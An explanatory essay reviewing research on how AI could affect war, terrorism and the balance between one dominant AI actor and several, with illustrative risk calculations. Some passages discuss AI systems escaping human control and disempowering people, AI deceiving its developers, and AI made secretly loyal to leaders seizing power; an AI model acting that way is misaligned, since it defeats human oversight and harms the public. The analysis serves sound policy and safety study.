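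### How smaller wars could become larger ones

Most research on AI and war is about the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars involving at least one smaller state or armed group could also lead to catastrophe. They consider three outcomes: war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI systems.

For the first, they multiply four quantities: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often efforts to calm the situation fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 60 conflicts a year, great powers join one in ten on opposite sides, one in ten of those creates pressure to escalate, and efforts to calm the situation fail in 1% of those cases. The annual chance of a great-power war is then about 0.6%. If AI raised the failure rate from 1% to 3%, the risk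 would triple even if the number of conflicts stayed the same.

Cheap autonomous weapons let a great power support a proxy with fewer of its own troops, so it may join more conflicts. If one of those weapons hit a rival great power's forces by mistake, AI-generated fake videos could make it harder for leaders to work out what happened. But AI could also improve early warning, and a great power that can plausibly deny its involvement may find it easier to back down.

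The historical evidence is mixed. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. One study found that great powers failed to deter attacks on their allies in 41% of 58 cases. Yet none of the dozens of proxy conflicts during the Cold War led to a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues take this as a sign of good crisis management rather than low risk. Either explanation is possible, since even if 50 conflicts each carried a 2% risk of such a war, there would be a 36% chance that none led to one.

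Kempkey and colleagues' argument about terrorism rests on the skills people gain in war zones. In recent data, roughly nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98% of deaths from terrorism occurred in countries already in conflict. Fighters can download an AI model anywhere, but they learn how to use weapons under fire and evade countermeasures in war. Kempkey and colleagues think attacks are likely to be more successful as fighters pass on these skills. So far, ordinary military skills have spread this way, but the researchers don't yet see AI capabilities doing so. A group able to kill on a huge scale may also choose not to, because it depends on local people for recruits and money.

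Loss of control is the most speculative of the three outcomes. A government that is losing a war might deploy an unreliable AI system because waiting seems worse, or let AI take over the work of officials who have fled. The government might then be too weak to notice or stop a failure. But armies also want predictable weapons. Kempkey and colleagues don't try to estimate the risk of losing control.

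They cautiously conclude that it is hard to defend the assumption that smaller wars matter much less than great-power conflict, at least for the first two outcomes. Their ratings express confidence that a risk will rise, not by how much, and they say the effect on great-power war may be small. They don't estimate the risk from great-power rivalry, so they can't compare the two. The spread of AI also appears in several of their pathways, so adding up the risks could count the same cause twice. Every pathway assumes that smaller actors obtain sufficiently capable AI, which cheaper development makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

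### One dominant AI actor or several

Not everyone who wants fewer AI developers wants one of them to win. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, calls for governments to build the means to halt frontier development everywhere. It compares this with a scenario in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. That scenario is based on writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

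The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of the danger in each scenario. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or a bad regime become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| One American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
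| States slow one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They judge that a single national AI project would reduce misuse but make war more likely than many private companies would. So even people who think the spread of AI is extremely dangerous don't assume that fewer developers would mean less conflict. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they come from an organisation that has long argued for a halt.

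The best argument for having few developers is that a single AI system that escaped human control might be able to disempower everyone, however careful the other developers were. If so, governments would have to prevent every project that could produce such a system, which would be easier while only a handful of companies could build one.

Defenders of a national project add that a government with a secure lead could afford to slow down and take precautions. Barnett and Scher reply that such a project would have to succeed at seven things, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, aligning its AI, turning its lead into a decisive advantage and preventing a power grab by its own leaders. If it had a 90% chance of succeeding at each, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 48% chance of succeeding at all seven.

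*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post inviting applications for grants from the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, argues for having several AI actors rather than one. A single organisation in control of the most powerful AI could impose values that much of the world rejects. It would attract ruthless people, because whoever won an internal struggle would control everything. An attacker would need to break into only one place. The organisation would also probably test its systems less thoroughly than many independent groups would, so it might miss signs that an AI was deceiving it.

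Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could seize power by making AI systems loyal to themselves, perhaps secretly, or by gaining exclusive access to the best ones. Today, anyone seizing power needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems replaced them, a small group would need only the systems' obedience. Rival developers with comparable systems would be harder to overpower and might discover the plot.

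A supporter of centralisation can answer that courts, legislatures and outside inspectors could check one project more easily than dozens. That answer works only if the overseers stay independent after the project becomes very powerful. Competition has a similar weakness, because two or three developers could collude, and a government could take over every developer in its territory. For example, having five American companies might provide little protection against a coup if one president could command them all.

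How many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe makes an enormous difference. Suppose each developer's system has a 10% chance of turning dangerous.

| Developers | One dangerous system is enough | A majority must be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

Extra developers greatly reduce the risk if the safe systems can contain a dangerous one, and greatly increase it if they can't. The figures assume that developers fail independently. If developers shared the same flaws, the risk in both columns would stay closer to 10%, and the number of developers would matter less than either side thinks. The first column, where safe systems can't contain a dangerous one, is probably the better guide to biological weapons, because defence against them is difficult. The second column may be the better guide to a dishonest government or an AI system that needs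 to take over many institutions.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests ways to make containment more likely, modelled on secure software. In the seL4 operating system kernel, each component can use only the parts of the computer it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one can't automatically take over the rest. Society could likewise rely on many specialised AI systems with limited powers. But engineers can decide what each component of seL4 may do, and nobody has that authority over rival states and companies. Any of them that gave its AI systems wider powers might gain an advantage.

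Getting to a world with one dominant actor could also be more dangerous than living in one. If a project appeared about to gain permanent control, rivals with nuclear weapons might attack before it succeeded. Fearon's commitment problem would be severe here, because once the project's owners had control, nobody could hold them to a promise to share power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* therefore treats the prospect of a takeover as a cause of war. The danger would be smaller if no rival noticed in time, but the secrecy this would require would also keep the public from overseeing the project.

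American dominance after the Cold War provides some evidence about how a leading power behaves. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, found that American military interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990. They caution that this doesn't mean the world as a whole had more conflict. The interventions were against much weaker opponents, and no great-power war occurred in those years, so supporters of a single dominant power could accept the finding and still prefer that arrangement.

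An overwhelmingly dominant AI actor might face no wars because nobody could resist it, but it could still oppress people indefinitely, and outsiders could not remove it. A world of several AI powers could have more frequent conflicts and still recover from most of them. It would be worse, however, if even one of those conflicts was likely to destroy civilisation, so the severity of the worst war matters more to this dispute than the number of wars.

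A coordinated halt would avoid both a single winner and an open race, but someone would have to enforce it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in under a halt as medium. States could give the power to inspect data centres and the power to punish violations to different governments, but each division of power would give another party a chance to block enforcement.
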